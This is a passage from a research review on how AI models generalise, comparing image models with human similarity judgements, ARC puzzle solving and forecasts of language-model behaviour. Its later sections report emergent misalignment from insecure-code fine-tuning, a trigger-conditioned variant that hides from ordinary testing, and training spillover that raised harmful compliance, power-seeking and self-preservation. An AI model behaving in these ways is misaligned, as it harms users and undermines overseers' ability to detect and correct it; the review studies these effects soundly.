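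BREEDS comes closest to testing how a model extends a concept. The training pictures for "dog" might show Dalmatians and schnauzers, while the test pictures show poodles and German shepherds. AligNet training improved ordinary classifiers the most. Before it, the largest classifier did worst and the smallest did best, but afterwards the order reversed. In general, models that started with lower scores gained more. The teacher started with the highest score and gained the least when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own labels, but it still improved on all four tests.

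BREEDS and AligNet both take their photographs from ImageNet, so a student could have been fine-tuned on other photographs of poodles and the teacher's similarity judgements about them. The poodles are new only to the simple classifier on top. The test shows that the representation lets a classifier extend "dog" from some breeds to others, but not that the network can handle animals unlike any in its training data.

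AligNet improved the captioning model CapPa's performance on ImageNet-A by a factor of 1.6. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet's effect on robustness as comparable to that of methods designed to improve it. They mainly compare it with adversarial training, in which a model trains on pictures altered to fool it. On ImageNet-A, an ordinary classifier with AligNet scored 15.2 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for one with adversarial training. On ImageNet-R, however, the AligNet classifier scored 40.2 per cent and the adversarially trained one scored 50.7 per cent. The models' original training mattered far more than either method. In the survey that supplied the adversarial-training figures, a model trained on images and text scored 50 per cent on ImageNet-A without AligNet or adversarial training.

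The gains were smaller for SigLIP2, a stronger successor to SigLIP. It still improved in most few-shot and BREEDS tests, but AligNet had little effect on its accuracy on the variants of ImageNet, or reduced it. Better image models may therefore benefit less from this kind of training.

Another test used people's judgements of how similar small patches of a picture look after distortion. Most models improved slightly, DINOv2 did not change significantly, and DINOv1 got significantly worse, though by less than one percentage point. The patch judgements are about appearance, whereas the choices in THINGS are mostly about what kind of thing an object is, so training on one kind need not improve agreement with the other.

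In most of the tests, the task is to decide which everyday word applies to a photograph. This is largely a question of meaning, so the results are much weaker evidence about factual questions. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is flawed and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement with it may not be desirable.

### How much the human choices contributed

Besides human judgements, an AligNet student gets further training on ImageNet photographs and learns from a teacher, SigLIP, that was already trained on an enormous number of images and texts. An ordinary classifier might improve just by copying SigLIP's representations, even if SigLIP had never been fitted to human judgements.

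Muttenthaler and colleagues test this with a control, UnAligNet, in the supplement to their preprint. UnAligNet uses the same teacher, triplet sampling method and fine-tuning, but omits the transformation fitted to human judgements. The table shows the students' agreement with people's choices in THINGS.

| Student | Original model | Teacher not fitted to people | Teacher fitted to people |
|---|---|---|---|
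| Ordinary classifier (ViT-B) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| CapPa | 40.6% | 47.0% | 62.1% |
| DINOv1 | 46.8% | 47.9% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |

For the ordinary classifier, about half of the improvement came from copying a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. DINOv1 gained little from copying the unfitted teacher, and DINOv2 got slightly worse. Fitting the teacher to human choices made every student much more like people than copying the unfitted teacher did.

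The human choices contributed much less to accuracy. In one-shot classification, the difference between students of the fitted and unfitted teachers was much smaller than the difference between AligNet students and the original models. The researchers conclude that most of the few-shot improvement came from the teacher and the training method rather than from the human choices. The fitted teacher still gave better results than the unfitted one in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a statistically significant advantage.

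The case for a human contribution on BREEDS is less direct. Some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four tests, and the teacher improved when it trained on its own labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters more here than the teacher does. But the students' own earlier training may have helped them, and training to group ImageNet photographs might have helped both them and the teacher. The best way to find out would be to run the unfitted teacher on BREEDS and ImageNet-A too, with the same photographs and number of training steps.

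Two other experiments help to explain the gains. When the researchers drew triplets at random, one-shot accuracy was consistently and substantially lower, so the choice of triplets matters as well as their labels. They also trained a network with random starting weights on AligNet's triplets alone. It did about as well as the other models on two of the BREEDS tests, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a SigLIP model of the same size. The triplets seem to teach the broad categories that BREEDS tests, while much of what one-shot learning needs comes from earlier training.

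It is unclear whether training the students requires human judgements or just information about broad categories. ImageNet already sorts its labels into a hierarchy, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. A further control could fit the teacher to odd-one-out choices computed from that hierarchy. If its students did as well, AligNet's benefit would come from knowledge that people had already recorded, and there would be little reason to collect millions of new judgements for this purpose. If they did worse, people's choices would have to contain something that the hierarchy lacks, such as which categories are closer to each other or which comparisons are ambiguous.

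Some evidence suggests that the human choices changed which features the models relied on within a category. The researchers compared two versions of an ordinary classifier, one trained with a teacher fitted to human choices and one with a teacher that wasn't, and found the 200 pairs of photographs on which they differed most. Some pairs showed the same kind of object in pictures that differed in colour or style. When 49 people rated how similar the contents of each pair were, their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the first version and −0.12 with the second. However, the researchers had told people to ignore superficial visual features. The result therefore shows that AligNet moved the model towards people's sense of what a picture contains, but people can see other kinds of similarity too.

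### DreamSim and the choice of similarity

DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes image models on a different kind of human judgement. Its dataset, NIGHTS, emphasises features such as shape, orientation and colour, which Rajabi and colleagues describe as mid-level similarities. In 2024, Sundaram and colleagues reported that models trained this way did better than the originals on several tasks, including counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and dividing an image into regions.

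Rajabi and colleagues used DreamSim to help identify what a person was looking at from their brain activity. Ten people had seen a series of pictures, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes on the scalp recorded electrical signals (EEG). The researchers trained a network to turn each recording into a representation close to that of the picture. For a new recording, the system chose the closest of 200 test pictures, all of objects absent from training, so a random guess would be right 0.5 per cent of the time.

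The table shows how often the system's first choice was correct, with and without DreamSim, for one EEG network. In the last two columns, the system had to identify pictures from the brain signals of a person whose recordings it hadn't trained on.

| Image model | Familiar person, original | Familiar person, DreamSim | New person, original | New person, DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 20.6% | 41.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
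| CLIP | 28.6% | 42.5% | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.2% | 49.6% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| SynCLR | 44.2% | 58.4% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 46.0% | 54.2% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Three models combined | 47.3% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

DreamSim made it easier to connect pictures with the brain signals of familiar people, improving every model's accuracy by between 8 and 21 percentage points. It did little to overcome the differences between people, however. For new people, the average gains were small, and DINO and the combined model showed practically no gain. Results also varied a lot between individuals. With OpenCLIP, for example, accuracy for one participant fell from 9.6 to 1.5 per cent.

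This task also favours human-like representations more than most tasks do. The system has to match pictures with human brain activity, so a model that groups pictures as people do should have an advantage. It would not necessarily have the same advantage in reading X-rays.

When Rajabi and colleagues tried gLocal on the same task, it performed about as well as the original models and sometimes better, but not as well as DreamSim. They think this is because people take in shape and colour almost at once, while the similarities that gLocal uses need more attention and a longer look. That is plausible, but DreamSim also fine-tunes the model, while gLocal only transforms its representations. Fine-tuning the same model in the same way on each kind of judgement would show which difference matters.

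## Comparisons of models and people on unfamiliar inputs

AligNet and DreamSim altered models to make them more human-like. Other studies leave the models' training unchanged and give models and people the same unfamiliar inputs. These studies can show how closely a model already matches the way people extend rules and categories, but not whether making it more human-like would improve its answers.

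### ARC puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

As in the number game, many rules fit the examples. Chollet wanted solvers to choose among them using expectations close to those he thought people are born with, such as that a scene consists of objects that can be counted and compared by shape and position. He also wanted solvers to prefer simple combinations of these ideas. The correct answers therefore follow the rule that people should find natural, and a high score suggests that a solver extends the examples much as the designer would.

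People averaged 64 per cent on a public set of the original puzzles, and *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that their errors often come from plausible guesses about the rule. Some answers marked wrong may therefore follow another rule that a reasonable person could prefer.

Models have improved quickly. When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, launched the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, human test-takers averaged 60 per cent and OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1 per cent. In July 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5 per cent. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed puzzles with interactive environments that an AI agent has to figure out as it goes, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent.

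### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce a correct grid without using the intended rule. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked three models to state their rules as well as fill in the grids. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the set, people generalised much better than the AI programs of the time. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people when it received each grid as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

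The researchers compared each stated rule with the rule the puzzle's designers intended. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as numbers and could run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

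In one puzzle, where numbers stand for colours, the solver should return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and return the second smallest of them. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but if the row is 5, 2, 8, the correct answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The actual test row didn't separate the two rules, so Claude's answer counted as correct. Similarly, the CoinRun agent looked successful until somebody moved the coin, because the earlier levels didn't separate its rule from the intended one.

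People's rules were more often about objects and shapes, while the models' were more often about cells, rows and numerical values. Some of this difference may come from the format. Nobody has tested whether people who saw only numbers would take similar shortcuts. The human figure of 7 per cent is also uncertain, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids. On the extreme assumption that all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's.

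When the models received pictures, their scores fell sharply, to 29 per cent for o3 and below 7 per cent for the other two. They often found the intended rule but failed to draw the right grid. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 5.8 per cent. Counting only correct grids can therefore make a model's generalisation look either more or less human than it is.

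These models are now old, and Beger and colleagues did not analyse the rules of newer ones. In a preliminary test of GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The digits are an arbitrary code, so this shouldn't matter to someone who has grasped the rule, but accuracy fell substantially on both sets. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual code. It remains unclear how far models that score above 90 per cent rely on such regularities.

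### Whether models make the same mistakes

In image recognition, a model can match people's accuracy while failing on quite different pictures. Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same pictures wrong, after allowing for chance. Let c be the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and e the share to expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Then

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e).

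Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80 pictures out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement, e, is 0.68. If they both get the same 12 pictures wrong, both are right on 72, so the observed agreement, c, is 0.84 and the error consistency is 0.5.

This measure does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a dog a cat and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Researchers therefore also use misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong.

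In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to existing data on how people and models name objects in distorted pictures. Distortions such as blur and low contrast have no common scale, so Xu and colleagues ranked them by how much each lowered human accuracy. They left out the most extreme distortions, where people could only guess and made no consistent errors for a model to match. Then they divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

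Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. Under severe distortion, the vision transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on heavily blurred or noisy pictures. Models trained on images paired with text ranked high at both levels of distortion, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

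Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually go together in mildly distorted pictures, so a network that relies on texture can succeed and fail on much the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Severe blur removes the texture but leaves the rough shape, and the two strategies then produce different results. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to check that a model behaves like people on slightly unusual inputs and then trust it on stranger ones. But the study doesn't establish that architecture is the cause, because the models also differed in their training and only four people judged each distorted condition.

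### Images built to make models disagree

A harsher test searches for pictures on which good models contradict each other, then asks people to decide. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with four classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. For each picture they chose two classifiers and gave each a different target, for instance "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A search procedure then adjusted the inputs to an image generator to make

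−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

as small as possible, where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The sum gets close to zero only when both classifiers are nearly certain of their conflicting answers. The researchers kept 1,008 pictures, and 60 people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two targets.

People largely agreed about the odd-looking pictures. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time. Each classifier matched people's choices on only 49 to 51 per cent of the pictures made to target it, which is no better than chance. The classifiers did no better even on pictures where all ten participants gave the same answer.

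The two classifiers give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the average agreement across the four classifiers has to be about 50 per cent whatever people choose. The informative finding is that no single classifier did much better than the others. One could have, because when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored 86 to 88 per cent.

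Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better idea of typical agreement. On average they agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent. Models that resisted adversarial changes better did not agree with people significantly more. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search selected cases on which good classifiers disagree. People may also have blind spots, but it is hard to run such a search against one person.

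### Whether human-like models perform better

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey, says that neither higher representational alignment nor better performance guarantees the other. So even if human-like representations help with new inputs, the most human-like models may not be the most accurate.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that the relationship is U-shaped, with the worst performance in the middle. They treat learning from a person as receiving messages over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog or a chair?", and the student uses the answers to place it among familiar things. If the student's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's with probability ε, each answer carries

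1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. At ε = 0 this is one bit. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5 the answers are worthless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are the wrong way round can reverse them all.

To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. The table uses one of their three measures of human-likeness and shows the average accuracy of small groups of these models on unusual pictures.

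| Test pictures | Five most human-like models | Five closest to the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that often fool models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

They found a similar pattern when models learned new classes from a few examples, even after allowing for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Human-likeness predicted about 20 per cent of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which are least like the photographs people had judged.

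The theory explains the right-hand side of the U better than the left. The theory puts the low point where student and teacher agree half the time, but the analysis measured each model's distance from the average of the 491 models, which need not be the same point. The least human-like models would benefit in the way the theory describes only if they systematically reversed people's judgements, and their low agreement may only mean that their judgements are largely unrelated to people's. Models of the same design also tended to cluster. All models of a type called BEiT were very unlike people and learned well from few examples, so part of the left-hand side may reflect other strengths of that design.

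In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be less human-like. They measured how far apart each existing model placed an original picture and a distorted copy, then compared these distances with people's ratings of picture quality. Models matched people less well if they were larger, had seen each training picture more often, or had been trained on pictures that their developers had altered more strongly, a common way to improve generalisation.

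This trade-off may be harmless. People easily see that a photograph is blurred, but a good classifier should treat a blurred cat and a sharp cat alike, as people do when asked what the animal is. On the odd-one-out task, by contrast, model size had no consistent effect on how well ImageNet classifiers agreed with people. A claim that a model is becoming less human-like is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which human judgement the model is being compared with.

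### Mixing two kinds of training

All these comparisons involve models that differ in several ways at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the training objective. A discriminative model learns which label y belongs to a picture x, while a generative model learns which pictures are probable in the first place. The probability of a picture and its label together combines the two:

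log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks of the same design with different weightings of the discriminative and generative terms. The weighting was set by α, which ran from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training.

A mixture matched people best on all six comparisons. The best α was 0.3 for attending to the parts of a picture that people find informative, and 0.8 for being unsure about the same pictures as people. It was around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four: judging how similar distorted patches look, judging how glossy a surface is, making the same errors as people on distorted pictures, and going by an object's shape when its texture suggests something else.

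The failure of purely generative training is partly to be expected, because such a network never learns the labels that several of the tests require. The more interesting result is that networks trained on labels did better when some generative training was added. The researchers think this is because a classifier can rely on local texture, while a model of whole pictures has to represent their overall shape. The mixed networks' errors were still less human-like than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which have had far more training data.

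In one of the six comparisons, a purely discriminative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a purely generative one with the same architecture, though a mixture beat both. This overturned an earlier conclusion. Storrs and colleagues had found in 2021 that a generative network predicted these judgements better, which seemed to favour generative learning, but their two networks also had different architectures.

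### Why the correlations don't show that human-likeness helps

Links between human-likeness and accuracy could mislead in the same way. Suppose every model trained on a small collection of pictures agrees with people 40 per cent of the time and scores 60 per cent on new pictures, while every model trained on a large collection agrees 50 per cent of the time and scores 75 per cent. Across all the models, human-likeness predicts accuracy perfectly. But the size of the collection could be responsible for both, so raising a model's agreement with people without giving it more pictures might not make it more accurate.

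Common causes could explain a link between human-likeness and few-shot learning. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger set of pictures tended to raise both, as did training a model to copy another. They corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, which removes some of the influence of such causes, but models with equal accuracy on these photographs can still differ in their data, size and design.

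The same problem affects conclusions against human-likeness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that developers who can't achieve high alignment might do better to avoid it altogether, but their data compare different models and don't show whether moving one model towards the middle of the U would make it worse. Similarly, the trade-off in vision transformers doesn't show that fitting a large one to human judgements would reduce its accuracy. The experiment on mixed training comes closer because it changes only the objective. It shows that the objective affects human-likeness, but not whether human-likeness affects anything else. Testing that requires changing human-likeness itself and including a matching control, as in the AligNet experiments.

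Human-likeness might also make models easier to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people examples of what activates a particular feature inside a vision transformer, then asked them to point to where it would respond in a new picture or to describe it in words. Across six models, features were easier to understand in the models that agreed with people about broad categories, while performance on other tasks made no apparent difference. This could matter for the version of imitative generalisation in which people judge an annotated network. But six models is a small sample, and they too differed in how they were trained.

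## Forecasts of how language models will generalise

People can be wrong about how a model will treat a new case, because this is a question of fact, even if how the model should treat it is a question of meaning. Users who have seen a model answer a few questions have to guess what else they can trust it with. Developers have to guess how training examples will change a model's behaviour beyond what the examples show. Studies of forecasts compare these guesses with what the model then did. They can show how far intuition can replace testing, but not whether a model trained on people's intuitions would behave better.

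### What users expect after seeing one answer

Someone who watches a stranger solve a calculus problem will assume the stranger can also add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, to f answering question x correctly.

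People use these inferences to decide what to ask, so one model can match or beat another on every question and still do worse in use. Suppose two models can both do arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the first model learns that it can only do arithmetic, asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem trusts it with all three subjects, asks ten questions on each and gets wrong answers to the ten on single-variable calculus.

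In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements. People mostly didn't change their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those.

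People's revisions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81 per cent of the time. Its predictions also suggest that a wrong answer changes people's minds more often than a right one. For instance, people lose confidence in a model's chemistry when it fails an easy question about colours, but gain little when it passes.

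Vafa and colleagues then asked eight models the questions and compared the answers with people's beliefs, as estimated by BERT. A model earns b points for a correct answer and α(1 − b) for a wrong one, so it scores badly if people trust it on questions it gets wrong. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. A larger α represents a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The table shows four of the models.

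| Model | User who must be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious user and worst for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. In one of their examples, people who saw Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong.

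This result is easy to overstate. In the last column α is 99, which puts nearly all the weight on questions the model got wrong, and the division removes the credit for getting fewer wrong. The column therefore mostly measures how much people would distrust a model's mistakes, and the differences between models are tiny. The scores imply that people give GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62 per cent chance of being right, and Alpaca's roughly 61 per cent. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 (invented figures), people who trusted answers at those rates would accept about 12 mistakes from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The scores also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and all eight models are now obsolete.

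Other studies found that people misjudge where AI systems will do well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people assume tasks that are difficult for people will also be difficult for a language model. Better information about a model's weaknesses might help people predict its performance. Developers could also try to make models succeed and fail where people expect. They would need people's expectations about the model, but not people's own answers to the questions it is asked.

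### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers have the harder task of predicting the effects of training that has not happened yet. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on computer code with security vulnerabilities could make it misbehave on tasks unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the finding surprising and says its mechanism remained underexplored.

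*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its misbehaviour elsewhere also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary testing could have missed it. Hunter and colleagues write that such results have repeatedly surprised the research community. This is only informal evidence that researchers forecast badly, because surprise afterwards doesn't show what probability they would have given the result beforehand.

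There is also no single rate of emergent misalignment to forecast, because the measured rate depends on the judge, the threshold for calling a response misaligned and the questions (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the length of the responses in the training data explained most of the apparent ability of a few good examples to cure misaligned models almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

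Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a later experiment in which Evans's team added 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a person's favourite soup or composer, to a model's training data. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. Someone checking the facts one by one would have had no reason to remove any of them. A person who read all 90 together might have recognised Hitler, but would still have had to guess that the model would take on his identity rather than just learn facts about him.

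### Fine-tuning as the choice of a character

If fine-tuning works by changing which character a model plays, people's knowledge of character might help them predict the results. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It recommends reasoning about AI assistants in partly human terms. According to Qureshi, when OpenAI replicated the insecure-code experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

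On this account, the training examples are evidence about who the Assistant is, and Bayes' rule shows how a few of them could have broad effects. Suppose a model starts with a 98 per cent probability that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer, 1 per cent that it is a careless one and 1 per cent that it is a malicious one. These programmers would write a particular kind of insecure code 1, 20 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. After three examples of such code, the probability is 89 per cent that the Assistant is malicious and 11 per cent that it is careless. The model would then behave maliciously in other areas.

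These numbers are invented, and the forecast depends heavily on them. If the careless programmer were ten times as probable as the malicious one beforehand, and both were equally likely to write the code, no number of examples would change that ratio, and the same data would produce a well-meaning but sloppy assistant. So even if the persona account is correct, using it to forecast requires knowing which characters the model has learned and how probable each one is.

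### Training one trait and measuring the others

In a preprint of October 2026, Hunter and colleagues tested the persona account and several other ways of predicting spillover, the change in one of a model's traits caused by training another. The 24 traits included cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and willingness to comply with harmful requests. The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before assistant training, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

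The researchers increased one trait at a time, in up to four ways. They instructed the model to show the trait, put eight examples in its prompt, fine-tuned it on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. The judge, another language model, then rated the model's responses for all 24 traits on a scale from 0 to 100, using at least 100 test questions per trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

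score for B after increasing A − score for B before.

Hunter and colleagues converted the ratings to log-odds, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, and divided them by the standard deviation across individual questions. A spillover of 1 is therefore a shift of one standard deviation. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait they were trying to increase.

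They then used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, to compare forecasts of the spillover from fine-tuning with the measured results. The correlation is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Basis of the forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
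| Average effect of training the model's other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning of the same trait in the same model | 0.42 |
| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21–0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations from human personality research | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| Effect in the reverse direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The rows cover slightly different sets of runs, so small differences mean little. But the best forecasts all came from experiments. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude, a recent model from Anthropic, the definitions of the traits and the test questions, but no results. They also gave it various theories of generalisation to work from, and none did clearly better than letting it use its own intuition. Even with one of the better theories, it got the direction of the spillover right only 64 per cent of the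 time.

A developer can get much better information by training another model on the same data, which takes a lot of compute, or by writing an instruction, which takes little. However, an instruction may predict the effects of fine-tuning better than it predicts the effects of other kinds of training. For reinforcement learning, too, the best forecast came from using the same method on other models (ρ = 0.63).

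### Drift and the case of cooperation

One of the better forecasts in the table does not depend on which trait the researchers trained. It predicts that training any trait will change trait B by the average amount that training the other traits changed it. Hunter and colleagues call this general tendency drift. On average, fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B claim to be sentient more often (+0.72), comply more with harmful requests (+0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99).

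The drift moved Qwen3.5-9B towards the version from before it was trained as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. A likely reason is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the training that made the model a polite and careful assistant. Someone thinking only about how cooperation relates to kindness would miss this effect.

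Averaged over the three models, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. In people, cooperativeness goes with the opposite pattern. Across all the effects of cooperation training, the forecast from human personality research correlated at −0.44 with the actual results.

Drift may account for part of this, because fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also made it more compliant with harmful requests and less caring. Data designed to teach no particular trait also raised harmful compliance, but only by 0.15. The examples of cooperation might also have taught the model to go along with whatever people ask. Testing this would require comparing different sets of examples of the same trait.

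Other seemingly benign traits also had worrying effects. Training a model to claim to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training it in rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57. Both effects were positive in all three models.

### How much human personality research helped

For the forecast based on human personality, Hunter and colleagues gave Claude a written summary of correlations from psychology, such as that honest, humble people tend to be less narcissistic. Claude supplied the rest by placing every trait on six broad dimensions. The forecast was that training one trait would raise traits with similar positions and lower those with opposite ones.

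Overall, this forecast had a correlation of 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the 58 effects where the human evidence was strongest. The correlations were between 0.49 and 0.71 for spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, but −0.14 for self-preservation, which has no clear counterpart in personality research. This suggests that knowledge of people can help to predict a model's behaviour on some traits but may fail on others that matter for safety.

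Correlations between people's traits also can't show whether training one trait affects another more than the reverse. If spiteful people tend to be power-seeking, then power-seeking people tend to be spiteful. Yet training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Correlations also don't show that changing one trait would change the other. Cooperative people are usually kind, but that doesn't show that teaching someone to cooperate would make them kinder.

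Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but leaves a lot unexplained. It fits their finding that the traits fell into three groups, which were much the same in all three models and partly resembled human personality. One group combined agreeableness and care for the user with low punitiveness. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced different spillover from the same trait, and the training method should matter less if training only selected a character.

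Nobody asked people to forecast any of these results. A psychologist who read the training examples might forecast them better or worse than Claude's table of correlations did. The table also gave the same forecast for all three models and did not account for drift. A fairer test would subtract the drift and then measure how well the correlations predict the remaining effects.

The measurements are uncertain because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Even a forecaster who knew the true average effects would not reach a correlation of 1, because results vary by chance between runs. The researchers also left out 24 of 240 runs in which training had not increased the targeted trait enough. One language model supplied all the scores. A second model agreed with it closely on a sample of 1,200 responses, but the researchers only spot-checked the scores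 against human ratings.

### Values that sound alike

In another preprint of October 2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied values instead of personality traits. They took 66 values, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They compared two training methods, fine-tuning on good responses and training the model to prefer one response over another. There was enough public data to use both methods for 49 of the values. They trained four models, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, on one value at a time.

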